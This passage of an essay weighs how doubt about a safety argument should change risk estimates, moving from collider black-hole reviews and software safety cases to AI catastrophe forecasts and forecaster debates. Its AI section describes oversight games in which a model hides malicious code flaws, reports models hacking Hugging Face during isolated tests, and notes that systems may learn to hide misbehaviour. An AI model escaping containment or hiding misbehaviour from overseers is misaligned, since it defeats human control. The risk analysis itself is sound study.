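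The remaining tenth is a real possibility because a black hole loses its charge through a process outside its edge, whereas Hawking radiation depends on the edge itself. If physicists are wrong only about the edge, black holes might still lose their charge but not evaporate. Giddings and Mangano thought this very unlikely but accepted that current knowledge didn't strictly exclude it.

The dense-star argument is more independent. It depends on how matter falls towards a small mass from distances much larger than the hole, so it doesn't require knowing what happens at the hole's edge. Like the discharge argument, it assumes that cosmic rays make the same holes as colliders, and it relies on estimates of how many they make. Only the part about slow growth inside the Earth doesn't rely on cosmic rays.

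The astronomical evidence is also less varied than it looks. The case relies on eight white dwarfs, and Johnson points out that the observations of five of them come only from a single 2007 paper. If that paper is wrong, three stars remain, which is probably enough. But a mistake in the calculation of how white dwarfs stop black holes would affect all the stars, however many there were. Neutron stars provide a partial backup. That evidence fails only if the most energetic cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei and high-energy neutrinos from space are either missing or unusually unreactive.

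Giddings and Mangano put no probability on any of the three failures. Suppose the other two arguments have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both failing, and the dense-star argument has a 1% chance of failing when they do. All three would then fail together one time in a million. Ord and colleagues assumed a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for the LHC's safety case, so the chance of catastrophe if the case failed had to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths under 1,000. With a failure probability of one in a million, that chance could be as high as 15%. The inputs are guesses, and the calculation covers only black holes, but it suggests that combining arguments can change whether the risk is acceptable.

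### Multi-legged arguments

Engineers who assess safety-critical software use the term "multi-legged argument" for one that supports a single safety claim with two or more separate lines of evidence. A British defence standard once suggested using logical proof for one leg and statistical testing for the other. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked out how much confidence the second leg adds.

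One example is the claim that software for shutting down a dangerous process when something goes wrong fails less than once in every 1,000 times it has to act. Two arguments support the claim. The first is a run of 4,602 tests without a failure, and the second is a formal verification that the software does what its specification requires. The testing argument depends on the oracle, which is whatever the testers use to decide whether each result is right, being correct. The verification argument depends on the specification being correct. These assumptions are different, but someone who misunderstands what the software should do may well get both the oracle and the specification wrong.

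In one example, verification alone and testing alone each leave a 12% chance that the claim is false. Using both lowers this to 4.5%, a substantial improvement, though multiplying the two chances as if they were independent would give 1.4%. With other inputs, testing alone leaves a 7.4% chance, and adding verification lowers it only to 6.2%, while multiplying would give 0.9%.

A successful second leg can even reduce confidence. Littlewood and Wright assumed, pessimistically, that software always passes verification against a wrong specification but sometimes fails against a correct one. A pass is then slight evidence that the specification is wrong. If the oracle that judges the test results is very likely to be wrong whenever the specification is, the pass also casts doubt on the tests. They didn't know whether real experts' beliefs ever have this structure. Approval from a reviewer who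 approves every flawed argument and rejects a few sound ones would likewise be slight evidence of a flaw.

### The worst-case bound

Engineers also need a figure for the overall risk when some doubt about the argument remains. They have sometimes reasoned that if they are 99% confident a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, they can safely treat it as 1 in 1,000. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, asked when this is justified.

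Let y be the claimed failure rate and x the doubt about the claim. With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and the worst rate consistent with it is y. With probability x the claim is false, and the worst possibility is that the system fails every time. The chance of failure on the next occasion is therefore at most

y(1 − x) + (1 × x) = x + y − xy

With 1% doubt about a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the guaranteed upper limit on the chance of failure is just over 1%, so the engineers' allowance of 1 in 1,000 is ten times too low. Someone who starts from a claim of 1 in 10,000 would need to be 99.91% confident in it to guarantee 1 in 1,000. Regulators sometimes set much stricter targets, such as one failure in a billion hours for flight-critical aircraft systems. By this method, the doubt about such a claim would also have to be below one in a billion.

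The bound is Ord and colleagues' formula with the fallback probability set to 1, which assumes that failure is certain if the argument is unsound. If the risk estimate in a collider report is one in a billion and the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues correctly use this number as a maximum, but the popular version wrongly presents it as a minimum. If the true fallback probability is also 1 in 1,000, the bound is a thousand times too high.

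Bishop and colleagues thought the bound was too pessimistic to be useful by itself. The bound improves quickly once the system has worked a few times, because a system that always fails would have failed on the first attempt. The table shows the worst case for a claimed failure rate of 0.05%.

| Uses without a failure | Starting with 90% confidence in the claim | Starting with 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
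| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

The figure can't fall below the original claim of 0.05%, however long the record, unless the expert gives some probability to the system having no faults.

Strigini (2023) argues that regulators should use this kind of calculation when they license new systems, and should study history to learn how much to doubt each kind of claim. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where costly safety assessments were badly wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, does not blame such errors on human wickedness. The method suits a protection system, because people can survive a failure and record it, but it is much less useful for a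 machine whose first failure would leave nobody to do so.

Assessors can also handle doubt about an argument by reducing what it has to prove, as they did when licensing the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. The design required the software in the main protection system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, and experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. The assessors then reviewed the whole plant and found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because they could rely more heavily on a simpler backup system built from hardware. Later testing supported the weaker figure with high confidence.

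### Putting numbers on confidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It may contain dozens of claims, and researchers have proposed many ways to combine the confidence in each claim into a figure for the whole argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined these proposals and found little evidence that they worked. The inventors had usually offered a single example with a plausible answer, rather than an experiment or a study of past cases. When Graydon and Holloway tried the methods on other examples, the methods could give implausible answers. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

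Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, present a new method that they describe as "simple, systematic and sound". It uses the way a safety case breaks large claims into smaller ones. Sound arithmetic would answer part of the criticism, but the result would still depend on how well people judge the small claims.

AI developers have begun to write safety cases too, and that ability is in doubt there. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) applied Assurance 2.0, a leading method for building such cases, to the most capable AI models. They examined a fragment of an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, in which several independent claims all had to be true. They concluded that high confidence in even the most basic claims would be very hard to reach, particularly where they involve judgements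 about the future, and that high confidence in a complete case would be harder still. This is a conjecture from one fragment, but arithmetic supports it. If a case needs ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. For a 99% chance overall, each claim would need about a 99.9% chance of being true.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. Suppose each of the ten claims has two supporting arguments, either of which would be enough, and each argument has a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that the whole case holds is 97.5%, compared with 60% when each claim has only one argument. If one percentage point of each 5% comes from a flaw the two arguments share, the chance is only 89%.

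### What a court could look at

All these methods need someone who understands the argument well enough to judge its parts. Most people who depend on a safety argument do not understand it that well, and neither do the judges who might have to rule on it. Johnson, a law professor, proposes that courts examine matters they are used to assessing instead of the physics.

A court could start with the underlying theory. Theories that have lasted a long time deserve more trust than new ones or ones still under rapid debate. Ellis, who led CERN's 2008 safety review, called the physics of microscopic black holes "a fast moving subject". The court could then look at how carefully people did the work, how many assumptions it needed, and where the data came from. The astronomers who measured those white dwarfs probably did not expect anyone to use their results in a safety case, and might have taken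 more care if they had.

Johnson's other two tests concern the scientists. One is whether the group's culture could lead honest people to overlook a danger. Physicists, too, can see what they expect to see. In a search for free quarks (quarks are the particles inside protons and neutrons), researchers got results that closely matched the charges theory predicted. They then repeated the analysis with a random number secretly added to the data, removing it only after they had finished, and the match disappeared.

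It also matters whether the assessors had something to gain. Three of the four people who wrote the Brookhaven review were planning to run experiments on the collider they were reviewing. For the LHC, CERN relied on a panel of its own physicists, who relied in turn on a paper by a panel member and a scientist who already had a visiting post at CERN arranged. Johnson writes that a drug company that did this would face "a scandal of epic proportions". Physicists also have little reason to warn of a disaster. They look foolish if it doesn't happen, and would have very little time to benefit from being right if it does. If the warning stops the experiment, nobody finds out whether it was correct.

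Independent experts are hard to find because, by CERN's count, half of the world's particle physicists use the laboratory. Johnson suggests comparing what experts say about their own project with what they say about other people's. In one book, for example, the physicist Lisa Randall called the risk of dangerous black holes at the LHC "essentially nonexistent". She also wrote there that the financial crisis came from events outside the range experts had considered, and that experts can be short-sighted and have conflicts of interest. A court could reasonably ask Randall why physicists should be trusted more than bankers, though there may be good reasons.

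These tests provide evidence about whether the safety argument is wrong, but almost none about how likely disaster would be if it were, because a biased panel doesn't make a collider any more likely to destroy the Earth. Johnson accepts this, thinks disaster is very unlikely, and takes no position on whether a court should have stopped the LHC.

A more serious difficulty is that nearly every frontier experiment would do badly on these tests, because the theory is new and the people who understand it are usually the ones who want to do the research. The tests are therefore better for comparing two safety arguments than for deciding whether one is good enough. They should also apply to critics, whose reputations or lawsuits may depend on the danger being real.

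Johnson also counts complexity against Giddings and Mangano, which is only partly fair. Each step in a 30-step chain of reasoning makes it weaker, because one mistake can break it. But three separate arguments make a paper more reliable if any one of them would be enough, even though they also make it longer and more complicated. A judge who distrusted long papers would undervalue Giddings and Mangano's, because its best feature is that it has several such arguments.

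### Replication and opposed teams

Ord and colleagues advise people who commission safety reports to have other researchers repeat the calculations independently, and to estimate the same risk using other theories and models. They also recommend splitting the assessors into two teams. A blue team tries to assess the risk objectively, a red team tries to show that the experiment is dangerous, and each repeatedly criticises the other's work.

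The physicist Francesco Calogero proposed the two teams in a 2000 article about the Brookhaven collider. He thanked several colleagues in the article without naming them, to avoid publicly linking them with the view that the machine might be dangerous. A red team would help with this problem because its members' job is to find flaws.

Ord and colleagues think that these methods could in many cases reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. The reduction depends on where the errors are. In the earlier illustration, an argument had a 0.1% chance of an inadequate theory, a 1% chance of an inadequate model and a 3% chance of a mistaken calculation, for a total of about 4.1%. If a second group independently repeats the calculations, the total falls to about 1.2%. If the second group also builds its own model, the total falls to about 0.26%. That is a sixteenfold improvement, but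 adding more groups that use the same theory could never bring the total below 0.1%. A reduction of several orders of magnitude would require arguments that don't share a theory, and for some questions there may be only one theory available.

The value of a red team or any other outside review also depends on how well reviewers can tell good work from bad. This matters for AI, where outside groups such as METR have begun to review developers' risk reports.

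Suppose a reviewer correctly judges whether an argument is sound 80% of the time. If an argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the reviewer's approval lowers this to about 0.25%. Lowering it to one in a million would take seven such approvals, assuming the reviewers' mistakes were independent. But several reviews can miss the same flaw, as all four engineering reviews of the LHC's magnets did.

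## Applying the formula to AI catastrophe estimates, high and low

In the collider dispute, skeptics thought the tiny risk given by a physical model was too low. For AI, several explicit models give a substantial risk of catastrophe, and skeptics think these figures are far too high.

Some of the same people have taken part in the disputes over accelerators and AI. Max Tegmark, who with Nick Bostrom had put the risk from accelerators below 1 in 10^12 per year, said in 2025 that he had calculated a 90% risk from highly advanced AI. Toby Ord gives a one in ten chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe in the coming century, according to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). Unaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies.

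Doubt about the argument changes high estimates much less than very low ones. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw lowers a 50% estimate by at most 0.05 percentage points, and even a 10% chance that the reasoning is worthless leaves at least 45%. To reduce a high estimate to a negligible one, a skeptic must either be almost certain that the argument is wrong or dispute the numbers in it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

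Later work most often starts from a model built by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) considers AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. He divides the route from such systems to a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

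| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
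| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all the premises.

In May 2022, a year after releasing the report, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for the premises. Faster AI progress can't fully explain the change. Even if the first two premises were certain, the other four would multiply to only 9.9%, so he must also have become more worried about a later premise or added some probability for catastrophes the six premises don't cover. In late 2025, he still gave a double-digit figure in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

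The argument fails if its probabilities are badly wrong or if its six steps poorly describe how a catastrophe would happen. A false premise is not an argument failure, because the model already allows for each premise being false, which is why it gives 5% and not 100%.

Carlsmith has similar doubts. The picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also notes that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to allow for these doubts when choosing the six probabilities, so a reader who discounts the 5% for the same reasons may be counting the doubts twice.

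### Multiplying many steps

Almost any event looks unlikely if you split the path to it into enough steps. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give a combined chance of about 11%. People are often reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

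In August 2015 Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance of surviving each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination.

But the stages were not independent. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a lasting favourite, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or a passing fad, with a 10% chance. His overall chance at any one stage, considered alone, is 50%, but his chance of surviving all six is 27%. Surviving the first stage is good evidence that he is a lasting favourite, so his chance at the second rises to 82%. If he survives that too, his chance at the third is 89%.

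Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so in principle they allow for this, but the conditions are hard to imagine vividly enough. The probability for the fifth premise assumes that AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and that people have failed to prevent it despite strong reasons to. Carlsmith writes that things would look "dire" by then, but still gives humanity a 60% chance of keeping control. A reader who thinks 60% is too high has a specific disagreement with the estimate, which is more useful than a general objection to long arguments.

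Some events require many things to happen, so a long chain of premises doesn't always give too low an answer, despite the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster who goes straight to the conclusion may overlook some of those requirements. Carlsmith tried to guard against both mistakes by restating the argument with fewer premises, and by estimating both the chance that things go well and the chance that they go badly.

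### A simulation that gave 1.6%

An entry in an AI essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy, used a chain like Carlsmith's to argue that the risk is lower than most people in the field think. Its author surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Their answers implied a risk between 10% and 50%. The author then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a probability for each step from the spread of answers and multiplied the draws together. The headline estimate was 1.6%, and more than half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%.

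The same people's answers can give such different figures because a single low draw makes the whole product low. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance, and the simulation draws each one separately. About two thirds of the simulated worlds then have a risk below 0.1%, but a few very dangerous worlds raise the average to 1.6%.

The average is the right figure for the overall probability of catastrophe because it weights each possible level of risk by how likely it is. A reader who is unsure how often arguments fail should likewise average over the possible failure rates. When the probability of each step is drawn independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so uncertainty about the steps doesn't lower the overall probability. The essay's result is therefore good evidence that a typical world is safer than the average suggests,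 but it is a poor reason to replace a 10% estimate with 1.6%.

The simulation also varied the numbers but kept the structure fixed, so catastrophe required all of the same steps in every simulated world. It drew the numbers separately, so AI was no more likely to be hard to stop in worlds where it was hard to align. If the probabilities of the six steps in the illustration rose and fell together, half of the worlds would have a 53% risk, the other half would have a risk of one in a million, and the average would be 27%. The essay acknowledges that its results hold only under quite specific structural assumptions. Running more simulations can't test those assumptions, because every run relies on them.

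### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin from the opposite end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four layers of protection:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau).
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so (a cultural plateau).
- Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us (alignment).
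- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight).

Destruction requires all four to fail, so the model multiplies the chance that the technical plateau fails by the chance that the ban fails if there is no plateau, and so on. It covers a few thousand years, and "destruction" can mean extinction, a drastic fall in population, or a loss of human autonomy.

| Chance that each layer works if the earlier ones fail | Chance of destruction |
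|---|---|
| 90% for every layer | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% for every layer | 6.25% |
| Plateau 10%, ban 20%, alignment 50%, oversight 40% | 21.6% |
| Plateau 5%, ban 30%, alignment 20%, oversight 10% | 47.9% |
| 10% for every layer | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that fairly conservative inputs give a risk of at least 5%, and that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out a significant risk. They also think the approach puts the burden of proof on skeptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive rather than just call stories of destruction speculative.

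A skeptic could get the risk down to 0.12% by giving each layer an 81% chance. That requires more confidence than it may seem to, because it includes an 81% chance of reliably controlling extremely powerful systems for thousands of years after attempts to align them have failed. But someone who thinks the technical plateau is nearly certain can reach a tiny figure without being optimistic about the other three layers.

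In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) accepts the formula but argues that its layers are linked. The best tool for overseeing powerful AI will probably be other AI, which people can rely on only if it is aligned. If half the possible oversight methods depend on aligned AI, the chance that oversight works after alignment fails drops from 50% to 25%, and the risk rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase, but it is 50%. If a further share of the methods depends on a successful ban, the risk rises to 10.4%.

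This is a good warning against choosing 50% out of ignorance. But it gives no reason to change the figure if someone had already imagined alignment failing and still thought oversight had an even chance of working.

Grossi's other objection concerns survival stories that nobody has thought of. Adding a fifth layer for them, with a 50% chance of working, would halve the risk to about 3.1%. If there were four unknown stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk would be 0.39%. Nobody has a basis for choosing between these assumptions, and Grossi concludes that the model probably can't supply a specific figure or even a range.

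Leonard Dung, another philosopher, draws a more hopeful conclusion. He argues that the method of Cappelen and colleagues gives an upper bound on the risk, because leaving out a survival story makes the risk look too high. A chain like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound, because it can leave out destruction stories, and Carlsmith says the same about his own premises. If the lower bound exceeded the upper one, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

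The bounds are only as reliable as the probabilities that go into them. If Carlsmith has overestimated the probabilities of his premises, his 5% isn't a lower bound. The two models also cover different outcomes over very different periods, so they would need a common definition to be compared.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their estimate is an upper bound, but doubt that the true figure is much lower. They compare the task to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, and it would be strange if the real reason were not on the list. But people know why their friends miss parties because they have been to many parties. The reactor analysts are a closer comparison, since they also thought they had covered the main routes to an accident, but missed what happened at Three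 Mile Island and Chernobyl. Those omissions led them to underestimate the risk, whereas omitting a survival story would inflate the estimate of AI risk.

### Tegmark's Compton constant

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton said in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating the odds of a runaway reaction to be slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark wants AI companies to similarly calculate the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, which he calls the Compton constant. His own estimate is 90%, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

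The calculation comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper by Tegmark and three of his students. They treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI, and gave each player a chess-style rating. Language models of different abilities competed in four games, including a debate and a game in which one player hides a malicious flaw in code. They then calculated how well a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger one, could control an AI rated 400 points above the first overseer. Oversight failed between 48% and 91% of the time, depending on the game, and failed more often against stronger systems.

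This estimate rests on more data than the others. But extending the game results to the fate of humanity requires assuming that the trends continue well beyond any system in the experiments, that real oversight resembles the harder games, that losing such a contest means losing control for good, and that somebody builds such an AI. Checking the games more carefully would do little to reduce doubts about these assumptions.

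If an argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the formula would quadruple Compton's estimate of one in three million but lower Tegmark's estimate of 90% only to 89.9%.

### Estimates without a model

Some of the most prominent estimates are personal judgments rather than the output of a model. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger was responding to a colleague's resignation over the pace of AI development. Hubinger considers the risk from current AI models low but worries about future systems that improve themselves,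 and he said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Hubinger's post gave reasons for concern, but no calculation leading from them to 10%. Readers therefore can't check for a wrong premise or an arithmetic error, and can only ask how far to trust his judgment. He knows the technology far better than most people, but he may also, like Carlsmith, spend much of his time with people who share his fears.

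Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports a wide range of other public estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance at 10% to 20%, but says that anyone who offers such a number is "just giving you their gut feeling". Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%.

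Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% has the same weakness as the collider estimate of one in a billion. It can hold only if the chance that his reasoning is wrong is below about one in 10,000, assuming catastrophe would be unlikely in that case. In Bailey's study, national laboratories measuring physical standards were badly wrong about one time in a thousand, which is ten times as often.

### Are the figures too unreliable to use?

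In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to estimate a probability. Insurers use records of similar events, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no suitable class of past events for human extinction by AI. Astronomers can use a well-tested theory to calculate the chance that an asteroid whose orbit they have measured will hit Earth, but nobody has such a theory of AI. That leaves subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't think is enough to justify a government imposing costly restrictions.

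Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' excellent records on elections and wars don't show skill at judging rare or unprecedented events. A forecaster who always says 1% when the true probability is one in 10,000 will score almost as well as one who gives the right figure, because an event with either probability hardly ever happens.

I think they are right that none of the AI figures deserves the kind of trust that an insurer's does. But a government that declines to use an estimate still has to decide what to allow, and its decision will depend on some view of the risk, as a laboratory's does when it decides whether to switch on a collider. The lack of a reliable number doesn't favor either letting companies build more powerful systems or stopping them.

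Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Better security against cyberattacks, for example, is worth having whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% or 0.01%. This approach works for cheap measures with other benefits, but not for a long halt to AI development, which would be well justified at 20% and might be a terrible mistake at 0.01%. Someone who rejects the halt because the figures are unreliable is still guessing that the risk is low.

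### How much trust a low estimate allows

With a danger argument, the formula for the overall probability is the same, but the large number is now the reported figure. Suppose A is an argument that gives a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe, and the fallback is 0.1%. Someone who gives the argument a 40% chance of being sound gets

(0.4 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.001) ≈ 20%

Someone who gives it a 0.04% chance gets

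(0.0004 × 0.5) + (0.9996 × 0.001) ≈ 0.12%

These happen to be the median estimates of a worried and a skeptical group of forecasters.

The first person thinks the argument is more likely wrong than right, while the second is almost certain that it is wrong. The second person's near-certainty doesn't depend on the choice of fallback. Even if there were no chance of catastrophe when the argument fails, an overall probability of 0.12% would allow at most a 0.24% chance that the argument is sound, because 0.0024 × 0.5 = 0.0012. So anyone who puts the overall probability at 0.12%, and accepts a 50% chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, must be over 99.7% sure that it fails.

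That is a lot of confidence about a question on which informed people disagree. Skeptics of high AI estimates can reasonably answer that they never accepted the 50%. They may think the reasoning is coherent but believe it leads to a much smaller number. The table shows how much this matters for someone whose overall estimate is 0.12%.

| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound | Most that the person can trust the argument | Least confidence that it fails |
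|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24% | 99.76% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| 1% | 12% | 88% |
| 0.2% | 60% | 40% |

In the last row, the skeptic can think that the argument is probably sound.

Carlsmith's chain shows how someone could end up there. Suppose a skeptic accepts all six steps as the right way to divide up the question, and agrees with him about the first two and the last. If the skeptic gives each of the other three a 10% chance, the product is 0.05%. This person has no quarrel with the structure of the argument, only with three of its numbers. (Yudkowsky would want to know whether the skeptic had really imagined the earlier steps coming true before choosing 10% each time.)

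Whether such a person distrusts the argument depends on what A covers. If A includes Carlsmith's probabilities, a skeptic who rejects three of them thinks the argument fails. If A includes only the six-step structure, the same skeptic trusts the argument but assigns a low P(X|A). The overall probability is 0.05% either way. Two people should therefore agree on what A covers before asking whether they disagree about the argument's soundness or its implications.

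### The fallback for AI

When an argument for danger fails, the risk is unknown rather than zero. Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that seek power on their own account. Even if it is wrong, someone might still use AI to make a biological weapon. The fallback for AI catastrophe in general should therefore be higher than the fallback for the kind Carlsmith describes.

The choice of fallback affects the skeptic's estimate much more than the worried person's. In the example above, raising it from 0.1% to 5% increases the worried person's estimate from 20% to 23% and the skeptic's from 0.12% to 5%. A skeptic who dismisses the argument is relying almost entirely on a low fallback and needs a reason for choosing it.

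Humanity's long survival does not provide one, because it is evidence about natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes, not about a technology that did not exist for nearly all of that time. Our species is about 300,000 years old, or 3,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 0.1% risk of extinction per century, we would have had only a 5% chance of lasting this long. Tegmark and Bostrom's selection effect weakens this evidence even for natural risks.

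The collider's defenders had much better evidence, because cosmic rays had already caused collisions at least as energetic as the collider's. We know of no equivalent natural record for AI. People have experience only with AI systems weaker than the ones they fear, which is like having observed only cosmic rays with less energy than the collider.

Perhaps the closest thing to a natural record is the absence of visible alien AIs, which *taxonomy of ai risk counterarguments* lists among the reasons for doubt. If civilisations could build superintelligence before they died out, the argument goes, we should have seen the results. This is weak evidence, because there may be no other civilisations close enough to see, and if an alien AI had spread through our part of the galaxy, we might not be here to notice. Seeing an alien AI would also not prove that AI is dangerous, since it might have coexisted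 peacefully with its makers.

The same list includes the points that predictions of enormous change are usually wrong, that people are drawn to stories about the apocalypse, and that some of those who raise the alarm have ulterior motives. These are reasons to distrust arguments that AI is dangerous, so they bear on P(¬A). They don't show that AI would be safe if those arguments failed, just as the physicists' conflicts of interest didn't make the collider dangerous. Another item does bear on the fallback, because if investors are right not to expect superintelligence soon, a catastrophe within the next decade is less likely whatever one thinks of Carlsmith's reasoning.

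AI can go wrong on a small scale first, which gives researchers a kind of evidence they lacked for the collider. According to Maxwell, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to be isolated. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems. Researchers can count such incidents and study how they happened.

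Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from those incidents is much harder than estimating the chance of a tied election from close ones. Nobody knows how many small failures to expect for each large one, or whether the ratio will stay the same as systems improve. Carlsmith adds that more capable systems will be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch. Fewer incidents could therefore mean either that developers have solved the problem or that their systems have learned to hide it.

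## Whether trust in arguments explains the gap between forecasters

The estimates of 20% and 0.12% in the earlier example are the real medians of two groups that debated AI risk for eight weeks in 2023. The two people in the example differed only in how much they trusted a danger argument, but the real groups could have trusted the same argument and put different dates or probabilities into it.

Argument failure is a crux if learning whether the argument is sound would substantially change at least one side's estimate. Suppose both sides would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if they knew the argument was sound and 0.1% if they knew it wasn't. They disagree only about how likely it is to be sound, and settling that would end the dispute. In a dispute about timelines, both sides accept the reasoning, but one expects AI to overtake humanity in 2045 and the other in 2450. Proof that the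 argument was sound would leave them just as far apart on the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. If they disagree about capabilities, they would need evidence of what AI systems can do to reach agreement.

If the gap comes from different timelines, it should shrink when the deadline moves back a few centuries. A gap that comes from distrust of the argument should stay large over any period, because more time doesn't make a bad argument sound. It should also be widest for the outcomes that depend most on the argument, and the skeptics should be wary of long arguments about other subjects too.

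### Eight weeks of debate

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found a large gap between the forecasts of experts in relevant fields and those of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over short periods. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Critics suggested that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for danger, or that the experts had spent too little time with thoughtful skeptics.

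FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024 and published an article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

They recruited 22 people. The 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

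The participants read background material, made forecasts, argued online and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

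The most worried skeptic ended with a lower estimate than the least worried concerned participant. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention AI had begun to get from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything a skeptic had said.

Each group could summarise the other's case well, so simple misunderstanding does not explain the gap between them well. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

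### Scoring a crux

The organisers and participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes and looked mainly for events that might happen by 2030. The participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four.

Rosenberg and colleagues scored the questions in two ways. One score, the value of information, is how much a person expects to learn about the catastrophe from the answer. If X is the catastrophe and C is the event in question, it is

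P(C) × D[P(X|C), P(X)] + P(¬C) × D[P(X|¬C), P(X)]

where D measures how far the new probability p is from the old one q:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

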